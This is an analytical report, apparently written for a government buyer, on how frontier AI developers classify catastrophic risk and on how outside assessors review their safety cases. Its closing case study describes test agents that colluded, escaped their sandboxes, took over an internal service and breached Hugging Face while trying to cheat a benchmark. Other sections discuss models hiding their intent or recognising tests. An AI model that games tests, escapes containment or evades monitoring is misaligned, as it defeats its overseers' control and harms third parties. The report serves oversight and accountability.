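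Companies deal with some of this uncertainty by precautionary classification, which means applying a threshold's safeguards when they can't rule out that a model has crossed it. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. OpenAI concluded only on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. Anthropic took a similar precaution when it applied stronger protections in May 2025.

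Precaution makes sense because missing a danger can be much worse than applying safeguards needlessly. If staff think there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, stronger safeguards are worth having whenever missing the danger would be more than five times as bad as applying the safeguards needlessly. Precaution also lets the company act before settling a hard scientific question. An auditor can check fairly easily whether the company took precautions by comparing when it recorded its doubt with when it switched on the safeguards.

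A precautionary classification can confuse a buyer. A company may place a model above a danger threshold because it "cannot rule out" the danger, even if it hasn't found it. A model that stays below the threshold because staff "found no evidence" may not be safer. The buyer therefore needs to know whether the company places a model above or below the threshold when it is unsure.

Precaution also doesn't show that the stronger safeguards are strong enough. OpenAI has no level above Critical, so a company in its position that couldn't rule out something even worse would have no higher level to apply and would have to rely on judgement or stop.

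### What decided recent cases

A written rule required OpenAI to do more before it could release Astra. The rule, which the *Preparedness Framework* sets for Critical models, also covers development, so OpenAI delayed parts of the work while it strengthened the safeguards. It paused some training for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August. It was still holding back some smaller experiments when it announced the Critical finding.

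OpenAI relied on judgement to conclude that the new safeguards were enough. When it announced this conclusion, it also said that a new wave of attacks on the safeguards was under way. Two days later it released the model and reported that it had carried out new rounds of automated attacks. OpenAI had plenty of earlier results to go on, so it didn't necessarily decide too soon. But an outsider can't tell from either post what result would have made it wait.

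OpenAI also released the model in stages. At launch, the general public could use Astra for defensive work, such as checking code for security problems, but not to create attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work first, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The framework required sufficient safeguards, and OpenAI chose to provide them by giving these groups different access. It expected the safeguards to interfere with some legitimate work at first, so it seems to have preferred to start too strict.

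OpenAI kept adding to the Astra system card after it decided to release the model. On 22 September it recorded that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and added Astra's results on the new versions (OpenAI, 2026). A week later it added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. These agents can act in ways that a chatbot waiting for questions can't, so anyone relying on the September judgement would want to know how much of it still applied.

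OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. The company said it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If it meant the standards in its framework, the framework required the delay, though someone still had to judge that the model fell short. If it meant internal standards that go further, OpenAI chose to do more than it had promised. An auditor who checked only for breaches might record both the release of Astra and the delay of its successor as compliant, and miss the difference between them.

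Anthropic's policy didn't require it to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, so that decision is easier to classify as a judgement beyond the rules. With Claude Mythos 5.2, the policy set the threshold for AI-assisted research, but staff had to judge whether the model met it. Other staff might have interpreted the same evidence differently and still followed the policy.

OpenAI has begun to put more of these judgements in writing. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any of the most advanced training runs. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. The post's guidelines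 were early and non-binding, and they concerned training more than release.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that, by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A central system called Control Room checks whether each job may continue and can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If OpenAI still regards a rigorous safety case as an aspiration, many of the approved cases probably fall well short of rigorous. An auditor could use Control Room's records to find out whether any job ran without an approved case, but would have to read the cases to judge their quality.

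OpenAI's November account of its stages combines a rule with a judgement in the same way. The company must hold a safety review between stages, but the reviewers decide how much evidence is enough. OpenAI says it will stop training or drop a release if the evidence falls short. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on a Chinese technology site, notes that OpenAI admits safety cases slow its releases but believes they make it more confident about going ahead. The reviews will be most convincing if they sometimes delay a model that the company badly wants to sell.

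### How much risk is acceptable

Even people who agreed on every number in a safety case could disagree about whether to release the model. Some people think there should be an absolute limit on risk, such as the 1 in 1,000 in the example, regardless of what other companies do or how useful the model is. Others think a company should count only how much its model adds to the risk from what is already available. Others think it should weigh the risk against the benefits.

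The result in the example depends on the standard. With safeguards that stop 99% of would-be attackers, the model narrowly meets the absolute limit. If a rival already sells an equally knowledgeable model with safeguards that stop only 90%, the new model adds almost no risk, because anyone who could get past its safeguards could probably have got past the rival's. By that reasoning, the company could weaken its safeguards to 90% and still add almost no risk, although it would then exceed the absolute limit nearly tenfold.

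An absolute limit doesn't loosen when a competitor behaves badly, and the public can understand and argue about it. But nobody can measure the risk precisely. If the true number of would-be attackers were 500 instead of 50, the added risk would be ten times higher, and the company might not know.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a limit that would be easier to measure. According to The Vanguard USA, developers would compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where a lower score means better prediction. They would promise not to go below an agreed level until they had better ways of understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. An auditor could check this promise with much less guesswork than a safety case requires. But perplexity is a rough measure of ability rather than risk, and a capable model can be safe in some settings and dangerous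 in others. Pachocki also notes that developers use different test data and that step-by-step reasoning can make a model more capable without changing its score.

Counting only the risk a model adds avoids penalising a careful company for its rivals' models. But every company can use the same excuse, so the baseline risk rises with each release. Anthropic seems to recognise this danger, because it requires extra approval for a risk report that relies heavily on this argument.

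The case for weighing benefits is perhaps strongest in cybersecurity. Attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws, so withholding a model can leave people less safe. OpenAI describes helping defenders as central to its work. Staged access gives the most dangerous abilities first to people who are likely to use them for repairs. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, since a vaccine usually takes much longer to make and distribute than a software update.

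A calculation of benefits can also depend on a guess about the worst case. Suppose the virus model would help scientists save 50 lives a year, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. If the risk of an attack is just under 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is about 10 lives a year, so the company should release the model. But if one attack in a hundred would kill 10 million people, the expected loss rises to about 100 lives a year, and the company should withhold it. No laboratory trial can establish whether one attack in a hundred or one in ten thousand would be that deadly. The company would also be estimating both the benefits and the harms itself, though most of the people who might die would not be its customers or shareholders.

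OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" could mean that the risk is below some fixed level, that Astra adds little to what attackers can already do, or that Astra's help to defenders justifies the remaining risk. The department could ask OpenAI which it meant.

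## How outside assessors review a developer's catastrophic-risk evaluations

The department can look beyond the developer's own answer and ask whether anyone outside the company has checked the tests and the reasoning behind the release. But "third parties tested the model" can describe very different kinds of work, some of which isn't a check on the company at all.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sorts outside assessment by its function. In confirmation, assessors check whether the developer's own tests support its conclusions. In robustness work, they test the same safety claims with methods they choose themselves. In supplementation, they contribute expertise or time to the developer's internal assessment.

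The Forum describes practices that its member companies use or are considering, so its account reflects the view of the companies under assessment. It says assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary" and suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold. But the evidence that a model is far from the threshold usually comes from the developer's own tests, which are what the assessor would be confirming.

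### What each kind of assessment can show

The most direct way for an outside assessor to confirm a result is to run the test again. Suppose a developer reports that a model scored 48% on a test of AI research, where 50% would cross a threshold. If the assessor repeats the test and gets 47%, a simple error is unlikely. If she gets 56% after slightly rewording the instructions, the developer can't rely on its original score to show that the model is below the threshold. The Forum reports that replication often reveals problems such as biased scoring and surprising sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. But a poor test can also give consistent results, so replication doesn't establish that the test is a good one.

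Another assessor might review the design of the test rather than its results. She could ask whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or just skill at puzzles, or whether a biology exam tests knowledge of how to make weapons or just general knowledge of microbes. Since she doesn't run the test, she won't notice if the company's staff ran it badly.

The Forum's third way of confirming a developer's work is a holistic review, which comes closest to what the department wants. The reviewer follows the whole argument from the evidence to the decision to release, looking for mistakes such as treating a failure to find danger as proof that there is none, or assuming that attackers will give up easily. The main limitation is that she works from documents, which describe only how the safeguards are meant to work.

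Robustness work can add evidence that the developer doesn't have. If two teams reach the same conclusion by different methods, they are less likely to have made the same mistake, though a model that recognises tests in general could mislead both. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in simulated scenarios where each acted as a research assistant inside an AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). One was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so they had less evidence about GPT-5.

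OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, outside testers examined the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. OpenAI describes these tests as a supplement to the tests it runs under its *Preparedness Framework*. An auditor checking compliance with the framework might therefore never review the outside tests, although they could be better evidence about the model than anything the auditor does review.

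Outside assessors can also test the safeguards by attacking them, though the Forum concedes that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release, when many more people are looking for them.

Supplementation may do more for safety than any of this. A virologist who helps write a test can correct a bad question before anyone relies on the answer. But she hasn't checked the company's claims, and she may never find out what the company concluded. If a developer's announcement mentions "external experts", the department should ask whether they were free to disagree with the company in public.

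### The pilot sabotage report

METR has published some of the most detailed holistic reviews. Its first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, appeared on 28 October 2025. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or hiding flaws in code for those successors to exploit.

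Anthropic gave three general reasons for thinking the risk was low: Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it couldn't reliably cover its tracks on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

METR saw the report without redactions, along with a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, samples of test data and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 was below a higher threshold for autonomy. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test. METR then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts agreed. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had completed only one interview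 by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistency.

Anthropic first said on the checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which turned out to be wrong, or at least too confident. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions might learn to hide them rather than lose them, and innocent-looking reasoning would then be weak evidence of good intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR doesn't accuse anyone of misleading it, and the episode is a good argument for outside review even of an honest company.

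An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic dealt with many of them, and the published review lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues. METR still thought Opus 4 might recognise a test without showing this in its written reasoning, which would make its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. METR also complained that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

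METR agreed that the risk was low despite these objections. It relied partly on experience with earlier models and on Opus 4's limited abilities. That was reasonable in 2025, but the argument from limited abilities gets weaker with each new model.

METR could not verify everything Anthropic told it. For instance, it had no direct way to check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had effectively gone into one model than another. METR had also signed a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. According to METR, Anthropic made no changes, and the process did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. Anthropic had also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in the risk report. METR found them small and justified, which gives readers some outside assurance that they don't hide an embarrassing result.

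### A second opinion on Claude Opus 4.6

On 11 February 2026 Anthropic completed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again arguing that the risk of a catastrophe through the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR received an unredacted copy and other materials. In March it agreed with the conclusion, but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

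METR's main doubt was about the alignment assessment. Opus 4.6 might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so there could have been other missed problems that nobody had found yet.

METR added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

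METR wrote a separate review of Anthropic's revised report, dated 3 March, but recommended that readers use its review of the original. This is good practice, because a review of only the corrected report wouldn't show how well the company reasoned before somebody corrected it. Buyers of a model that METR hasn't reviewed will be relying on that kind of uncorrected reasoning.

### A correct conclusion with inadequate evidence

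The third review, published in May, is the most useful for the department because METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected its reasons for it. Anthropic's February risk report argued, in its section on AI systems that automate research and development, that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR again had access to unpublished material, including some from its previous review.

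Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. A researcher who uses a model every day may not know how much of her work it could do without her.

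METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Suppose a company asks 15 researchers whether a model could replace a colleague, and 14 say no while one leaves the question blank. If the company reports 15 noes, readers will think its experts were unanimous, although the fifteenth may have been unsure. Even 15 actual noes would be compatible with 18% of the company's researchers thinking yes, since a random sample of 15 from a large staff would then all say no about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

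Another problem was that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation. METR pointed out that a model might greatly speed up AI research while people still did part of the work, which could also contribute to a catastrophe. The objection looks stronger since November, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the release. It had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating any key field. METR still called the report's own evidence "inadequate".

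METR recommended a larger survey with less leading framing and more detailed answers, and evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. Anthropic prepared changes to the section, which METR covered in an updated review, but METR again directed readers to its review of the original version.

### Why later evidence can't justify an earlier release

Suppose a ferry company wants to know whether its new ferry can safely carry 400 passengers. It asks a few of the crew, who say it probably can, and starts selling tickets. After three months of full crossings, an inspector correctly concludes that the ferry is safe. The company was right too, but on the first morning it had no good reason to believe the ferry was safe, so it was testing the ferry on passengers who didn't know they were part of a test.

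Because AI developers release more capable models every few months, a weak safety argument is a problem even when its conclusion is true. If such an argument happens to be right about Opus 4.6, the developer will have a false sense of how well its method works. The same method could lead to a false conclusion about the model's successor, and nothing in the developer's experience would have warned it.

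What happens after a release can still be strong evidence about the model. In a hypothetical example, a company releases a model that has a 10% chance of being able to automate a whole field of research. If it can, there is an 80% chance that somebody will notice and publicly report it within three months. After three months without such a report, the chance that the model has this ability falls to about 2% (0.02 ÷ 0.92). The company may feel vindicated, but when it released the model, it accepted a 10% chance that the model had this ability.

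A lack of reports is much weaker evidence about sabotage. If there is a 10% chance that a model is covertly sabotaging work, and a 10% chance that anyone would notice within three months, three months without a report lowers the probability of sabotage only to about 9% (0.09 ÷ 0.99). METR therefore had better reason to rely on months without reports in its review of automated research than in its review of sabotage, although in the sabotage review it also noted that there had been no dramatic new demonstrations of ability.

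METR's later evidence included the absence of public reports, which was only informative after release because people had to be able to use the model before they could report anything. But METR could in principle have run its own tests of Opus 4.6 before release, if it had been given access and enough time. An assessor who wants to support a release decision should try to get that kind of evidence early.

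A department considering buying access to Opus 4.6 in May could properly use everything METR knew by then, so the review supports a decision made in May even though it can't support the one Anthropic made in February. But Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview by May, and METR's agreement didn't apply to that newer model because the review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

### Reviews since May

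METR published its next review of a risk report on 5 November, but the review covered models as of 15 July, almost four months earlier. METR's access had improved, but the delay remained. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage, which appeared in the model's system card on 9 July 2026 and included pre-release versions. This timing was more useful for a release decision, although the assessment covered a narrower question than a full risk report does.

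METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed four companies rather than a single model before release.

Outsiders have also investigated incidents, but access to a company's records helps them much less if they don't have time to read them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two people from METR and one from another non-profit examined the incident. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

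### Levels of assurance

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who campaigns for independent audits, and his co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels to describe such differences. At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, with enough access for their findings to hold up even if the company tries to deceive them. Readers can be more confident in a favourable finding at a higher level because there are fewer ways for it to be wrong.

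The checklist and interviews in METR's first review were a sensible way to catch honest mistakes, and they caught one. They would have been a poor defence against deliberate deception, because METR got its answers from Anthropic and could compare them with only one employee's account. Readers who already trust Anthropic to be honest need less assurance.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

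In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same. Later that month OpenAI published the terms it wanted outside assessors to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the terms listed four areas to test and seven principles, which included time for the company to fix problems before assessors published them. A delay is sensible if assessors find a way to misuse a model that is already on sale, but harder to defend if they find that the company misjudged a risk.

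The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November with its four assessors differ a good deal.

| Assessor | What it can examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, including some unreleased ones, with training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models while they train | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. |
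| METR | Records and saved versions of models from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed. |
| Transluce | A handful of models, some internal tests of alignment, and safety case documents | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |

Goodfire's work seems to be mostly what the Forum calls supplementation. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. METR will do robustness work, since it can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. Transluce will mainly review the design of OpenAI's tests and run some tests of its own.

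Apollo's task is the most like checking a safety case. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. They will examine four claims about whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control:

- training didn't reward such behaviour;
- demanding tests don't bring it out;
- it hasn't happened while employees were using the models;
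- people would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Someone could accept any one of these claims and doubt the others. If the last claim is false, good results on the second and third are less convincing, because the assessors may have missed what they were looking for.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks, starting in early December, and can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. They can ask for more. OpenAI decides whether to agree, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

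OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, but it covers computing costs and lends Transluce's staff equipment and desks. The lack of payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Transluce still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. It hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, and OpenAI will decide how much it gets. An assessor who needs the company's goodwill for her next project might soften her criticism in this one.

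OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as any company would before giving outsiders access to an unreleased model. But it might also use these grounds to keep out a troublesome critic.

### Who controls what the assessors publish

Transluce has the final say over what it writes, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask it to remove confidential information. Apollo has similar terms, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's assurance that OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both organisations are allowed to explain how the redactions affected their conclusions.

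That right is valuable because it lets readers take a refusal into account when they judge a finding. Suppose Apollo reports that it found no sign of sabotage during internal use, but that OpenAI withheld the logs for three of the eight weeks Apollo asked about. The department would know not to put much weight on the finding. It would be much worse off if Apollo had to publish the same conclusion without mentioning the missing logs. Even with that disclosure, the department couldn't check Apollo's conclusion for itself. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) notes that limits on publishing the supporting evidence could make it hard for third parties to review how Apollo reached its findings.

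The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a larger gap. If Transluce found something alarming in a model that OpenAI's staff used every day, it couldn't tell the public. It would give the full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them. If the danger arose mainly inside the company, the response would depend on that committee.

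Transluce's work next year may be more relevant to the department than anything in the first phase. Infobae reports that Transluce plans to study how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. An assessor who did this before a particular release could tell the department what result would have made OpenAI wait. The details aren't final, and Transluce describes the plan more modestly as a fuller assessment of OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

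Critics were quick to compare the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. Staff are often franker in a message to a colleague than in a document they know an outsider will read, so this is a serious omission. Mother Jones argued that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company has the last word on much of what the investigators examine. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

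OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It has a point about standards. ITPro also quotes OpenAI as offering assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data, which is far more than outside testers have usually had. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements are a real improvement on what came before but fall short of what Altman promised. For the department, the promise matters less than whether an assessor could have found the problem it is worried about. The agreements concern alignment, so someone worried about biological weapons would learn almost nothing from them.

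### The dismissed researchers

Outside assessors depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, whatever a contract allows. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an early *Wall Street Journal* report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

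Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. Korbak believes he was really fired for warning for months that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said the company told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

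In a letter to OpenAI's leadership published on 8 October, the three said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly and work with outside experts as they had before, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

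In a public statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It also said that it forgives good-faith mistakes and was about to sign contracts with outside assessors.

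Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the further breach was, and it may have legitimate reasons for keeping an employment matter private. The researchers have an obvious interest in having their version believed. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and an assessor who receives leaked secrets may find it harder to get access next time.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right, though. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI notices that a test was badly designed, and an assessor asks her how it went. She knows that the company dismissed METR's main contact, and that he says he never learned exactly what he had done wrong. She might answer narrowly and leave out the flaw. The assessor would record the interview as helpful, and neither the public nor the company's leadership would learn about the flaw. OpenAI could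 make this less likely by telling staff precisely what they may share with each assessor, so that answering honestly doesn't feel risky.

Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, but for a narrower assessment than METR had asked for.

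## Cases in which compliance and safety came apart

In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached a real company, Hugging Face, during a safety test of how well they could attack computer systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires it to measure this ability. METR helped to investigate the breach. The models were plainly dangerous in that setting, but it is much less clear whether OpenAI had broken any of its own rules.

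Real cases are usually hard to place in the two-by-two table of compliance and safety, because outsiders often can't establish either. For each case, it helps to ask what the rules required, whether the company followed them, and whether we can learn anything about the danger from the answer.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In the test, called ExploitGym, a model has to find and exploit a software flaw. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model that it never intended to release. Both ran as agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. The agents found unauthorised ways to communicate with one another and get online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they gained the equivalent of administrator access to one computer cluster and downloaded four private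 code repositories.

The agents were mostly trying to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of the company's models had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Some agents declined to join in, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning. Others wrongly inferred that OpenAI's grader also checked how they found an answer, so they carried on for days after finding one it would have accepted, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

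OpenAI had several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised channel and agents getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had disabled an internal service, OpenAI discovered that the agents had taken control of it. Staff closed the routes they knew about and restarted the cyber evaluations on 7 July.

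Within a week the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and four days later OpenAI linked it to its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI agrees that some of the signs should have triggered an earlier response.

### What the rules required of a model under test

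OpenAI had two frameworks in force that July: version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws such as California's SB 53. Most of the duties in both concern deployment.

Besides its rule about external deployment, the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against a High cyber model's own misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase that OpenAI doesn't define. Running hundreds of agents for days on the company's research computers might count. But OpenAI could reply that this was testing, which comes before deployment. Its account of the stages supports that reply by putting testing under research rather than internal deployment, but OpenAI published the account in November, four months after the breach.

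OpenAI's framework can apply during development if the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage. It can also cover important agents that only employees use. When it is unclear whether a model is covered, the Safety Advisory Group decides. An auditor could check whether the group had made a decision about the research model, but would have trouble calling the decision itself a breach.

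OpenAI's security duties begin earlier, while a model is still in development. For High models, it promised appropriate security controls, including layered defences, access limited to what each job needs, and staff on call around the clock. These duties applied to the research model only if it had reached High, and OpenAI's August summary of the incident doesn't give its level. If the model had reached High, an auditor visiting a week before the breach could have found a sandbox, a monitoring tool that raised alerts, and staff who investigated them. OpenAI would have passed an audit that checked only whether these controls existed.

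To judge whether the controls were strong enough, she would have had to anticipate attacks through undiscovered flaws. The list wouldn't have helped her much, because OpenAI wrote it largely to address a different danger. Its clause on threat modelling concerns people who might gain access to the model or misuse it, but in July the attack came from the model itself.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that OpenAI runs models in sandboxes with outgoing connections restricted by default. OpenAI had such restrictions, so it did what the framework describes, even though the agents got past them.

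The strongest case for a breach by OpenAI seems to involve a promise unrelated to deployment. OpenAI promised that if it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The team that noticed the agents' behaviour in late May arguably had such evidence. OpenAI strengthened its defences on 5 and 6 July, but the leaders who handled that response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The promise has no deadline and doesn't specify who must be told about the evidence, so auditors might disagree about whether OpenAI broke it or only carried out the review late.

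A critic could also argue that the research model had already reached Critical, in which case OpenAI had to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. One of the two ways a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity is by being able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI's technical report says the agents successfully attacked "hardened production environments", which sounds similar. However, the agents pooled their work across many test runs, and the threshold concerns what a single model can do. OpenAI didn't place any model at Critical until September. Even if the critic is right, much of the evidence that the model had reached Critical came from the breach itself.

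OpenAI appears to have followed one rule that made its ExploitGym test riskier. The *Preparedness Framework* tells staff to test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available tools, because an attacker would try to get the same. So OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that stop customers from using the model for dangerous cyber work. Testing this way is good practice, but the framework has no matching rule for containing a model that staff have deliberately made easier to misuse.

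Neither OpenAI's summary of the incident nor press reports of the lawsuit that followed identify a framework clause that OpenAI broke. But no outside reviewer has published a check of OpenAI's conduct against the framework, so its compliance is unconfirmed. Three weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI thus came close to admitting that following the framework wouldn't have been enough.

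### What the breach showed about the models

In explaining why High cyber capability matters, the *Preparedness Framework* had warned that a model able to act alone for long periods and get past sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. But the framework tied the safeguards against misalignment to large-scale internal deployment, so a model could become dangerous in this way during a test, before those safeguards clearly applied.

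The harm was far below what the *Preparedness Framework* counts as severe, and below the threshold OpenAI sets in the other framework, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The breach matters because of the ability it revealed. An auditor who waited for harm on either scale before questioning the safeguards would not have questioned them in July.

A buyer can't assume the result applies to a product. Customers never had access to the research model. They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied private data into a public Hugging Face dataset. But the version available to customers had protections that OpenAI had left off during the test. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise computer infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran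 with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

That is a large reduction, but the summary gives only the ratio, not the rates with and without the protections. If a model without them broke into something in one of every 20 hard tasks, a hundredfold reduction would bring the rate down to one in 2,000, and a customer who ran 10,000 such tasks should still expect about five break-ins. If the original rate was one in 20,000, the customer would probably never see one. OpenAI also designed this evaluation after the incident, when it knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

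OpenAI's claim about monitoring also benefits from hindsight. The company had systems that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be right, but an earlier alert wouldn't necessarily have prevented the breach. In late June, an alert did reach people who could have stopped the test, and they let it continue.

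OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor could check this rule against the logs, which makes it far more useful than a promise to respond appropriately. The rule would also have addressed a problem that occurred in June.

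### California's lawsuit

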